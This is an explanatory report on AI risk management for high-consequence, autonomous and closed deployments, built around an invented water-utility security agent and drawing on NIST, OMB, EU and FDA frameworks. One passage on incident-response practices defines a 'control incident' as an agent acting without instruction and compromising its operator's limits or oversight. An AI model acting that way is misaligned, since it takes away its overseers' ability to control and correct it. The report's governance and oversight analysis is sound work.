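# Risk management for AI systems in high-consequence and restricted deployments

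## What AI risk frameworks ask for, and why the deployment setting matters

AI risk management means identifying how an AI system could cause harm, judging how likely and serious that harm is, and deciding what to do about it. In the United States, the usual starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector, so it has to cover both a shop's chatbot and a power station's automated control room. The framework is much harder to apply when an error could kill people, when a system acts without anyone's approval, or when secrecy or limited release keeps outsiders from examining the system.

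### Risk as likelihood and consequence

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A frequent mishap that does little damage can therefore carry less risk than a rare one that does a great deal. It also follows that a model has no risk level apart from its deployment setting, meaning its users, tasks, surroundings, connected equipment and safeguards.

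Suppose that one language model does two jobs. In an office it drafts letters to customers, and at a waterworks it opens and closes valves. In each job it produces 10,000 outputs a year and gets one in a thousand wrong. (These figures, like the costs below, are invented.) A simple way to compare the jobs is to work out the expected harm per year:

expected yearly harm = n × e × (1 − c) × h

In this formula, n is the number of outputs, e is the error rate, c is the share of errors caught in time, and h is the average harm from an error that gets through. The model makes 10 errors a year in the letters. If a clerk reads every letter before posting it and catches nine errors in ten, one bad letter goes out each year, and at $100 for an apology and a correction, the expected harm is $100 a year. The valves also receive 10 wrong commands a year, but they move at once, so nobody catches any in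 time. Most wrong commands do little, but a few burst a pipe. If the average damage is $20,000, the expected harm is $200,000 a year, which is 2,000 times as much from the same model with the same error rate. The lack of review accounts for a factor of 10, and the greater average harm per error accounts for a factor of 200.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes risk as a function of likelihood and magnitude but doesn't specify the function, so multiplying them is only one option. Multiplying gives the same expected annual loss, $100,000, for a thousand $100 errors a year and for a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a billion-dollar disaster. Most people would not treat these alike, and neither does NIST, which gives the most urgent priority to safety risks that could cause serious injury or death. A high-consequence deployment is one in which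 an error, or a run of errors, could cause death, large-scale damage or irreversible harm. The definition includes runs of errors because multiplying ignores when errors happen. A model that sends the same wrong command to fifty valves in one minute can do far more damage than one that makes fifty separate mistakes over five years.

### The running example: a water utility

The running example is an invented water utility. It has an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks using other software, on the network that controls its pumps and valves. That network has no outside connection, so the vendor cannot access the agent remotely. The agent looks for signs that an intruder has taken over a computer, and it disconnects any computer it suspects has been taken over without asking anyone. It does this about 2,000 times a year. It also recommends pump settings, but an operator decides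 whether to use them.

The main danger is that the agent disconnects the wrong computer. Some machines on the network only store reports, and losing one for an hour is a nuisance. But if the agent cuts off a machine that passes commands to the pumps, operators can lose control of a pumping station and water pressure can fall across its district. Taps run dry, fire hydrants may fail, and dirty groundwater can seep into leaky pipes. If one disconnection in a thousand were wrong, the utility would have two wrong ones a year, and it couldn't predict from the error rate alone which computers would be affected. Leaving every suspect computer connected is also risky, since an intruder with access to the pumps could cause the same loss of pressure on purpose.

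NIST already plans to address systems of this sort. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a version of the AI RMF adapted for critical infrastructure, which NIST calls a profile. The note's list of possible systems begins with AI agents that respond autonomously to cybersecurity incidents within tested guardrails.

### Govern, map, measure and manage

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Nearly all of them describe an outcome that an organisation should be able to demonstrate, and let it choose the method.

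The Govern function concerns the organisation itself. Its leaders write policies, assign responsibilities to named people, keep an inventory of AI systems, train staff, and plan for retiring systems safely and for failures in suppliers' products. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. NIST expects this work to continue throughout the other three functions.

For the map function, the utility would write down what its agent is for, where it will run, what its limits are and how people will oversee it. It would then estimate the likelihood and size of each possible impact, good or bad, using past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. The utility should notice at this stage that the agent can't easily tell a report server from a pump controller, even though errors on the two would have very different consequences for the town. By the end, it should know enough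 to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

The Measure function produces evidence through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which means checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its use. NIST asks for tests before deployment and regularly afterwards, under conditions similar to the deployment setting, and for a record of any risk that the organisation cannot measure. The organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and can fail safely. It should also show that the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, does not exceed its risk tolerance, the level of risk it has decided in advance to accept.

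The decisions fall under the manage function. The utility compares the agent with alternatives that use no AI, ranks the risks, and chooses to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It documents the residual risk, assigns people to switch the agent off if it acts inconsistently with its purpose, and plans for monitoring, incident response and recovery.

NIST does not intend the AI RMF as a checklist. Once a governance structure exists, organisations may take the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with map, and they should revisit earlier work as they learn more. They may also select only some of the categories. Knowing that an organisation follows the AI RMF is therefore of little use by itself, because the organisation could be addressing all 72 outcomes or a dozen.

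### A voluntary framework without risk limits

Congress directed NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use.

The framework also sets no limit on acceptable risk. NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance where no existing guideline does. Five of the 72 outcomes, including the safety outcome described above, refer to this tolerance, so their strictness depends on a standard that each organisation sets for itself. A utility with a lax tolerance could pass the residual-risk test with a dangerous agent. The lack of a limit also weakens the document's strongest instruction, which is to stop development and deployment safely where the risk is unacceptable,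 for example where catastrophic risks are present, because someone must still decide what counts as unacceptable. NIST partly acknowledges the problem, saying that as long as people cannot settle how to specify tolerances, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable".

In the 2023 text of the framework, NIST expected to hold a formal review by 2028. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision will probably change the core of the document, because one whole category under the govern function concerns workforce diversity. It need not change risk tolerance or the measurement of safety. In mid-2026, NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described version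 1.0 as "being revised", and the agency does not appear to have published a draft.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The attorney Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite older documents. NIST has begun to adopt the term. Recent federal guidance on "SI agents" is therefore about AI agents, and the new name does not by itself indicate a more powerful class of system.

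### Why AI risk is hard to measure

NIST admits to seven difficulties in measuring AI risk, and the water utility could run into all of them.

The utility's agent comes from a vendor, which may measure risk differently from the utility and may not disclose its methods. The vendor might report what share of intrusions the agent detects, when the utility needs to know how often the agent cuts off a healthy pump controller. NIST finds no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and warns that people can oversimplify a measure or game it. If the model is also inscrutable, an engineer who sees one wrong disconnection cannot easily tell whether it was an isolated error or the first of many.

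Laboratory results may also differ from what happens in operation. Results from early in a system's life may differ from later ones, because some risks stay latent until the system changes. Other risks emerge that nobody listed at the start, and the utility needs a way to track them.

The last difficulty is comparing the agent with a human baseline. If the agent replaces a security analyst, the utility should ask how often the analyst would have disconnected the wrong computer. But people and AI systems do the job differently, so the result can depend on whether the utility measures errors or speed. The analyst might make fewer mistakes than the agent but take an hour over each decision, which is a long time to leave an intruder on a pump network.

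According to NIST, an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. In high-consequence deployments, the more important mistake to avoid is assuming that an unmeasured risk is low. For example, if a utility has no way to detect its AI agent's errors, the fact that it has never found one is little evidence that the agent is reliable.

NIST has since done some work on these problems. Its ARIA 0.1 pilot (NIST, 2025) combined model tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field testing. NIST then merged the judgements of expert annotators and the perceptions of human testers in what it calls measurement trees. Such evidence can reveal kinds of failure that a laboratory test would miss, but it is much less suited to estimating how often a rare, dangerous error occurs, which is the estimate the utility most needs.

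NIST is also working on how to match evaluations to uses. In its playbook for the AI RMF, it already tells users that the setting affects which evaluation methods are appropriate. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October 2026, starts from the same observation, that requirements and methods vary widely between fields and many parts of an evaluation apply only to one application. The water utility may therefore learn very little from a good score in another industry.

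### What the ISO standards add

Three international standards often appear alongside the AI RMF. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), contains general guidelines for managing any kind of risk. NIST took its definition of risk management from the 2018 edition and its definition of residual risk from a companion vocabulary, ISO Guide 73. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the AI RMF offers no certification. The certificate covers how the organisation works, so a certified utility could still have an unsafe agent on its pump network. None of the three standards sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Schlenoff's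 keynote for a summit of the American National Standards Institute dated ISO/IEC 23894 to February 2023 and ISO/IEC 42001 to December 2023. The same timeline runs to February 2026, when no consensus standards yet existed for AI agents.

### Severe consequences, authority and restricted access

People tend to call an AI system "high-risk" or "sensitive" without saying what they mean. They may mean that an error could do grave harm, that the system is allowed to do a lot without a person approving its actions first (its authority), or that outsiders cannot freely examine the system (a restricted deployment). Each of these properties can occur without the others.

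| Deployment | Could an error do grave harm? | Does it act without approval? | Is it closed to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program on open sale that suggests drug doses, which a pharmacist must approve | Yes | No | No |
| The spam filter of a public email service | No | Yes | No |
| A tool that drafts minutes of routine meetings on a classified network, for a clerk to correct | No | No | Yes |
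| The water utility's agent when it disconnects computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same agent when it recommends pump settings | Yes | No | Yes |

The formula for expected harm helps distinguish the properties. Severe consequences mean a large h. High authority tends to mean a small c, because no person can stop an error before it takes effect, although an automatic safeguard might. Restriction does not necessarily change any of the numbers, but it makes them less certain, since fewer people can check the error rate or test the safeguards, and mistakes inside a closed system can go unreported for longer. The properties therefore need different remedies. Requiring approval for every disconnection would not make the utility's agent easier for outsiders to examine, and letting inspectors in would not make it less harmful for a district to lose its water.

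An agent's authority depends on the task, so the utility's agent has two rows in the table. A "no" in the authority column may not hold in practice. NIST cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and an operator who accepts every recommended pump setting without checking it has in effect given the agent authority it doesn't have under the rules.

### Isolated deployments and limited-access models

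A deployment can be closed to outsiders for two different reasons. In an isolated deployment, the system runs on a classified, disconnected or otherwise closed network, as the water utility's agent does. The model may be an ordinary commercial product that anyone can buy and test elsewhere, but outsiders cannot observe its use in the deployment, including the connected machines, the logs and the mistakes. Even the utility's vendor cannot watch the agent at work. The utility can, but it may know little about how the vendor built and trained the model.

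By contrast, only the developer's staff or selected outside users can use a limited-access model, though it may run on ordinary computers. The developer knows far more about the model than anyone else, and outsiders must ask for access to check the developer's account of it.

A model can have substantial authority long before its developer releases it. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the National Security Agency, have issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The practices concern agents that work on long tasks with limited human supervision, especially models not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards. Whether these limited-access, high-authority models also meet the test of severe consequences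 depends on what they can reach from the developer's network.

Both kinds of restriction can apply at once, as when a developer installs an unreleased model on a classified network. Outsiders then cannot examine the model or how it is used. The operator may not be able to explain the errors it sees, and the developer, who understands the model, may never see them. Some outcomes in NIST's AI RMF, such as consulting affected communities, become difficult to meet as written.

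## Deciding which deployments need strict treatment

An organisation with fifty AI systems cannot give all of them the testing and supervision that the water utility's agent needs, and most do not need it. It has to sort them, usually before it has much evidence about any of them. If it puts a dangerous system in the lenient group, the mistake is hard to notice later because that system never undergoes the tests that would have revealed the danger.

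Governments and companies sort AI systems in three main ways. Some keep a list of uses that count as serious. Others assess how much a system influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Several newer proposals classify systems by what the underlying model can do, whatever its owner uses it for. These methods can classify the same system differently, as they do for the utility's agent.

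### Sorting by listed use

A list is quick to use and easy for outsiders to check because it doesn't require estimating probabilities. If the list includes trains, for example, it covers software that controls a train.

The main US list is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or memorandum M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, and it sets rules for how agencies manage their own AI. Its strict category is high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets such as classified information, or access to critical government services or to things like housing,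 credit and jobs.

OMB does not define "principal basis" any further, but it writes "a" principal basis rather than "the", so an agency cannot avoid the high-impact category just by citing a second source of evidence. Human sign-off doesn't exempt a use either, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If an official signs every refusal of a benefit but relies on an AI score for each one, the score is plainly a principal basis for the refusals. A search tool that finds the relevant pages of a claimant's file for the official to read probably is not one.

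OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis. They include safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, movements of robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people, medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, and decisions about federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The agency must normally publish a summary of the decision with its justification. (The invented utility is not a federal agency, so none of this would bind it. A federal agency that ran the same agent on its own waterworks would have to comply.)

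For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. It has to:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment
- monitor the system in use
- train the operators
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The Office of Management and Budget also requires an agency that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data to test the product another way, such as by querying the service or by sending the vendor test data and collecting the results. Sending data is weaker because the vendor runs the test on its own product.

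An agency can lawfully avoid some of these duties for a pilot if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out when possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limits on scale or duration, and even a small pilot can be dangerous. The utility could call a three-month trial at one pumping station a pilot, but a failure could cut off water to the district that station serves.

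The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system. A waiver requires a written risk assessment finding that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. If a high-impact use does not comply and has no exemption, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance.

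Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares M-25-21 with the 2024 memorandum it replaced, which had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. M-25-21 adds the pilot exemption and drops a requirement for public notice. It also lets any uninvolved colleague do the independent review, which the 2024 memorandum reserved for the chief AI officer or an advisory board. Langevin also considers the new waiver standard more permissive, but the 2024 memorandum already allowed waivers for an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, so this change seems to be mostly in tone.

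Langevin found, more worryingly, that agencies apply the rules through quite different procedures. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and the Department of Labor uses an assessment form that does not appear to be public. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC was still working out its procedure. The same tool could therefore be classified as high-impact in one agency and not in another.

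The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses lists, but it applies to private companies as well as public bodies. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a lift or many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in an annex covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can argue that a system in the annex poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception.

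The annex includes safety components in the supply of water, which seems to cover the utility's agent. But according to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. If the vendor sold the disconnecting function as a separate product, it would probably fall outside the list, even though it is the more dangerous of the agent's two functions. The drafters may not have considered security software that can cut off a pump controller.

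The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses it. If a police force later adopts an army's image-recognition system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. M-25-21 excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category of government computer systems, and exempts intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules. Both civilian lists therefore omit some of the deployments with the gravest consequences and the least outside scrutiny. The US government used to have a separate list of prohibited and high-impact national-security uses.

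The original text of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules would apply to uses in the annex, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The proposal changes the law only once the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so an organisation should take its deadline from the current consolidated Act, not an older summary.

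### Sorting by influence and consequence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) use a method that needs no list. ASME published it in 2018 in V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that adapts it for AI that produces evidence about drugs.

The user first states the question the model will help answer, then describes the model's role and the other evidence available. Two ratings then determine the model risk. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence is the seriousness of the harm if the decision is wrong. The model risk determines how much proof of the model's credibility the user must supply.

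One of the FDA's examples concerns a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A company wants an AI model to decide which patients need monitoring in hospital after a dose. If the model alone decides, its influence and the consequence of an error are both high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing the batch. The extra check reduces the model's influence, which lowers the risk.

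Neither rating includes the model's accuracy. The ratings determine how much proof of accuracy to demand, so an organisation that relied on good accuracy at this stage would be assuming what it still had to prove.

OMB's "principal basis" test applies the same idea with only two levels of influence. The grid below uses three levels for each rating. The levels and treatments are examples, because ASME leaves the scale to the user.

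| Influence on the decision | Low consequence: a nuisance that staff can soon fix | Medium consequence: costly damage or minor injury | High consequence: death, large-scale damage or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: the output takes effect by itself, or the person has little else to go on | Standard | Strict | Strict |
| Medium: the output is the main evidence, but the person checks it against other evidence | Light | Standard | Strict |
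| Low: the person could decide well without the output | Light | Light | Standard |

The agent's disconnections belong in the top right-hand cell of the grid. The agent acts by itself. It cannot easily tell a report server from a pump controller, so the utility should rate the worst plausible case, even if the average consequence is small. The utility should also consider a run of errors, which the grid otherwise leaves out.

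The agent's work on pump settings starts in a lower cell. If the operator works out a setting from the gauges and the expected demand before looking at the agent's recommendation, the consequence of a bad setting is high but the agent's influence is low, so the task gets standard treatment. If the utility later lets the agent change the settings itself, its influence becomes high and the task moves up two cells to strict treatment, even though the model and the pumps are the same.

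The task can also move up without any change in the agent's permissions, if the operator starts deferring to the agent. The utility can check for this by measuring how often the operator adopts the agent's setting when the two disagree. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 recommendations, and 900 match the setting the operator had already worked out. If the operator adopts the agent's setting in 95 of the other 100 cases, the agent is in effect deciding almost every case where they disagree. The overall rate of agreement is a poor guide, because it would be 90% even if the operator ignored the agent. The operator may be right to defer if the agent is better at the job, but the agent's influence is still high.

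In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) base the form of supervision on the level of risk. People monitor a low-risk system and intervene when necessary, but they take an active part in the decisions of a medium- or high-risk system. An organisation that combines this rule with the grid could reason in a circle, rating a system's influence as low because a person reviews every output and then using that rating to justify dropping the review. To prevent this, the utility should record the conditions that each rating depends on and rate the task again if any of them changes.

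### Sorting by the model's capabilities

Both of these methods assume that someone knows what the system is for. That assumption is less reliable for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that these models can serve many purposes. A model that helps one laboratory design vaccines might help someone else design a weapon, which no list of its intended uses would include. The danger also exists before deployment, because someone could steal the model.

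Developers set their own capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Legislators have looked for something easier to measure. A US bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would cover models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold becomes a less reliable guide to ability as developers learn to train strong models with less computing.

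*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short policy proposal, calls for a common scale of AI hazards. It names no author or sponsoring organisation, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has. Under the plan, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national-security and health agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, and federal examiners inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk. The proposal argues that without a common scale, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain about who is liable.

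The proposal draws partly on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, which sort facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they contain and how far the harm from an uncontrolled release could spread. Active safeguards do not lower a facility's category, because the category determines what safeguards it needs. An AI scale could usefully copy that rule, but AI has no measurement equivalent to weighing plutonium. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticising a different framework, notes that even cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and expects the missing pieces to take years. Six months may be enough to publish a set of levels, but it is probably too short to develop a reliable way of assigning models to them.

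The other comparison, with the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives weaker support for sorting by model alone. Each level is a set of laboratory precautions, and a laboratory chooses one based on both the organism and the work. Growing large quantities of a virus can call for a higher level than testing a patient's sample for it. An AI scale that ignored the work would give the utility's agent a low rating if it ran on a small, unremarkable model, even though the agent could cut off a district's water. It would also give a frontier model a high rating when the model was only used to edit meeting minutes. That rating would be a good reason to protect the model from theft, but not to test the minutes for rare catastrophic errors.

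Capability therefore works better as an additional reason for strictness than as a replacement for the grid. A cautious organisation could give strict treatment to any system that at least one of the three methods picks out. This would include some harmless systems at first, but the organisation could relax their treatment once it had evidence, which is much less harmful than discovering a missed system through an accident.

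### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 is a rare test of how organisations behave when a label carries real duties. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by 3 April 2026 (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

Some agencies reported full compliance. The Department of Labor said it had implemented every required practice and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which included tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. Completed fields are only weak evidence of good testing, but they give outsiders answers to question.

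Other agencies had gaps. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, yet its own inventory showed that neither the monitoring protocols nor the independent review was finished. The State Department retired one use, and its inventory had no information about an appeal process for the other two.

The Environmental Protection Agency changed a records-management system's label from high-impact to not high-impact. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact, which freed them from the minimum practices. The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

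The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days. An agency can follow the practices without publishing an inventory, but outsiders then can't tell whether it does.

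Several results are hard to interpret. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses, and the General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels. The difference between 90 uses at Veterans Affairs and one at Labor may reflect the agencies' work, since hospitals have many safety-critical tasks. It may also reflect how strictly each agency interprets "principal basis". In the only active waiver that FedScoop describes, the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not consider the tool high-impact and so should not have needed a waiver.

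### Telling a correction from an escape

Reclassification can be proper. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant, and if the staff at Oak Ridge use it to draft emails and summarise meetings, its output is not a principal basis for anything significant. The original high-impact label was then a mistake. But if a manager used it to rank job applicants and interviewed only the top five, it would be high-impact, because its output would largely determine who had a chance of a job. FedScoop gives no reason for the change, so readers cannot tell from the inventory entry whether it was a correction.

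A change that removes duties just as they fall due looks suspicious but doesn't prove evasion. Many agencies first look closely at their inventories around a deadline, and they will find real mistakes.

The best evidence is a dated record of what the system does in practice. It should identify the decision the output informs and the other evidence the decision-maker has. It should also state whether the use has changed, the agency has learned something new about it, or only the label has changed. Someone who is not responsible for meeting the deadline should approve the change of label, and the record should list the events that would reverse it.

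Suppose the water utility has let its agent change pump settings, and now wants to move that task back from strict to standard treatment. A convincing record would show when engineers removed the agent's permission to send commands to the pumps, and include a test confirming the removal. It would also include several months of logs in which the operator worked out a setting first and usually kept it when the agent disagreed. A note that "the operator remains responsible for all settings" would not be enough, because it could be true while the agent still controlled the pumps.

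M-25-21 requires part of such a record. An agency must document in writing any decision that a use in one of the 15 presumed categories is not high-impact. The duty is less clear for uses outside those categories that the agency itself once labelled high-impact, which could easily include an office assistant or a records system. The Office of Management and Budget tells chief AI officers to track determinations centrally and asks agencies to publish a summary of each one. Agencies should do both for every downward change and keep the old entry next to the new one, because the latest inventory alone doesn't show that a use was ever in the strict category.

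## Adapting a general framework to a particular setting

The water utility has put its agent's disconnections in the strict group, so it must now decide what strict treatment involves. The AI RMF lists 72 outcomes, but they have to fit any organisation, so someone must turn "the system can fail safely" into a statement about particular pumps before an engineer can check it. Such statements belong in a profile, a version of the framework adapted to one sector, technology or use. An agency can write a profile for a whole sector, or an organisation can write one for a single system.

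The framework needs more adaptation for isolated deployments than for most others. Several parts of it assume that people outside the organisation can see the system, or at least hear about its failures. If the utility copies those parts into its plans unchanged, it will either fail to meet them or, more probably, declare them met on weak evidence.

### How to write a profile

Writing a profile begins with choosing the outcomes that apply. NIST lets organisations select only some of them, which makes it easy to drop inconvenient ones without comment. It is safer to start with all 72 and record a reason for each one left out. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, can matter even for a program that disconnects computers. If the agent misjudges old equipment more often than new, and the oldest pumping stations serve the poorest districts, people in those districts will lose their water repeatedly.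 The utility should keep that outcome at least until it has compared error rates between stations.

The author then rewrites each chosen outcome as a testable requirement. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) sets a useful standard, that guidance should be "measurable or at least documentable". A programmer might check a requirement with an automated test, or an auditor might check it by reading records, and the result need not be a number. "Test the agent under realistic conditions" is too vague, because two honest engineers could disagree about whether the utility had done it. "Run the agent for 14 days on a copy of the control network before installing any update" is testable, though 14 days may turn out to be too short. Requirements that call only for a document are weaker than those that call for a result, because a utility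 can keep perfect records of an agent that is still dangerous.

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework may help with rewriting a general framework for a particular setting. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations use to build their own assessments from their test objectives.

Each requirement also needs to specify the form of evidence and name the person who must produce it. This is difficult when the vendor and the operator each have only part of the relevant information. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that an organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Under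 that rule, the vendor would be responsible for how it trained the model, and the utility for anything that depends on its logs. The utility should write this division into its contract, because no general guidance settles it yet. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

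Finally, the author records what the organisation cannot do, why, and what it will do instead. An outsider might notice a missing test in an open deployment, but nobody will on a closed network unless the record mentions it. The profile should also state which version of the AI RMF it adapts, because NIST is revising the framework and the numbering of outcomes could change.

### Where the framework assumes openness

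Under Map 5.1, an organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each possible impact. NIST says these estimates can draw on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outside the team, "or other data". Public reports will be of limited use to the utility because operators of other closed networks have the same reasons to keep quiet. The incidents it can read about will mostly involve chatbots and other visible products, so a lack of reports about pump controllers does not show that they are safe.

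A utility can partly replace public reports with its own records of near misses and a confidential exchange with other operators. If its AI agent makes two wrong disconnections a year, and one in twenty of those affects a pump controller, the utility would see such an accident once every ten years on average. Twenty utilities with the same agent and similar networks would together see an average of two a year.

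NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers definitions for such an exchange. It defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies also recommend a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. The utility would have to widen the agencies' definitions, though. Their "control incident" involves an agent that takes significant action without instruction and compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed. When the utility's agent disconnects a healthy pump controller, it is doing its assigned job badly, so the worst accident on the network might not count as a control incident.

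Even with better definitions, members of a private exchange may leave out embarrassing cases, and nobody outside the group can search the reports for patterns the members missed. The utility also has to trust that the other networks resemble its own.

Measure 1.3, on who takes part in assessments, is weaker than it first appears. It calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors", so the utility could satisfy it with its own staff. The utility will be tempted to do this in an isolated deployment, because an outside assessor needs permission to enter the site and read the logs. An internal expert may well know the network better than any outsider, but may also work for the manager who wants the agent running soon. For a high-consequence deployment, the profile should remove the "or" and require at least one independent assessor, admitted under confidentiality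 terms. This outside review would still be limited, because the utility chooses the few assessors and they can't publish their disagreements.

The same outcome covers consultation with affected communities, but only as necessary under the organisation's own risk tolerance. The utility can consult people about the consequences of a failure without describing its network. It can ask the hospital how many hours its tanks would last, and the fire service which districts have no other source of water. The answers belong in the estimate of harm. However, residents consulted in this way can only describe what a loss of water would do to them, and can't challenge the utility's view of how likely it is, because they can't see the evidence.

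Under Govern 5.1, an organisation should have policies to collect and use feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. These people can work for the same organisation, so operators on the night shift may count, and they are probably the utility's best source. Feedback from the public is less useful because residents have no way of knowing when an AI agent has caused a problem. A resident with a dry tap will report low pressure, and the utility has to compare the complaint with the log of disconnections in that district to find out whether the agent was responsible. This detects only failures that residents notice, and only after they happen, so near misses go unreported. The complaint line also gives residents little chance to question whether the utility should use an agent at all.

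The last gap is easy to overlook because it is in the text introducing the measure function rather than in a numbered outcome. There, NIST calls for measurement in "an open and transparent process". Complete openness would be dangerous here, since an intruder could learn from a full test report which behaviour the agent ignores. Barrett and colleagues accept in their 2025 profile that developers can leave security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or information-sharing organisations can see them.

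The utility could publish how it tests the agent and who reviews the results, while keeping the results confidential. It could also give its board the pass mark in writing before the test begins, so that nobody can adjust it later. But outside experts often find flaws in a test by examining the data, which they could not do here. The public would have to trust the utility's statement that the agent passed.

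### Outcomes that already suit a closed network

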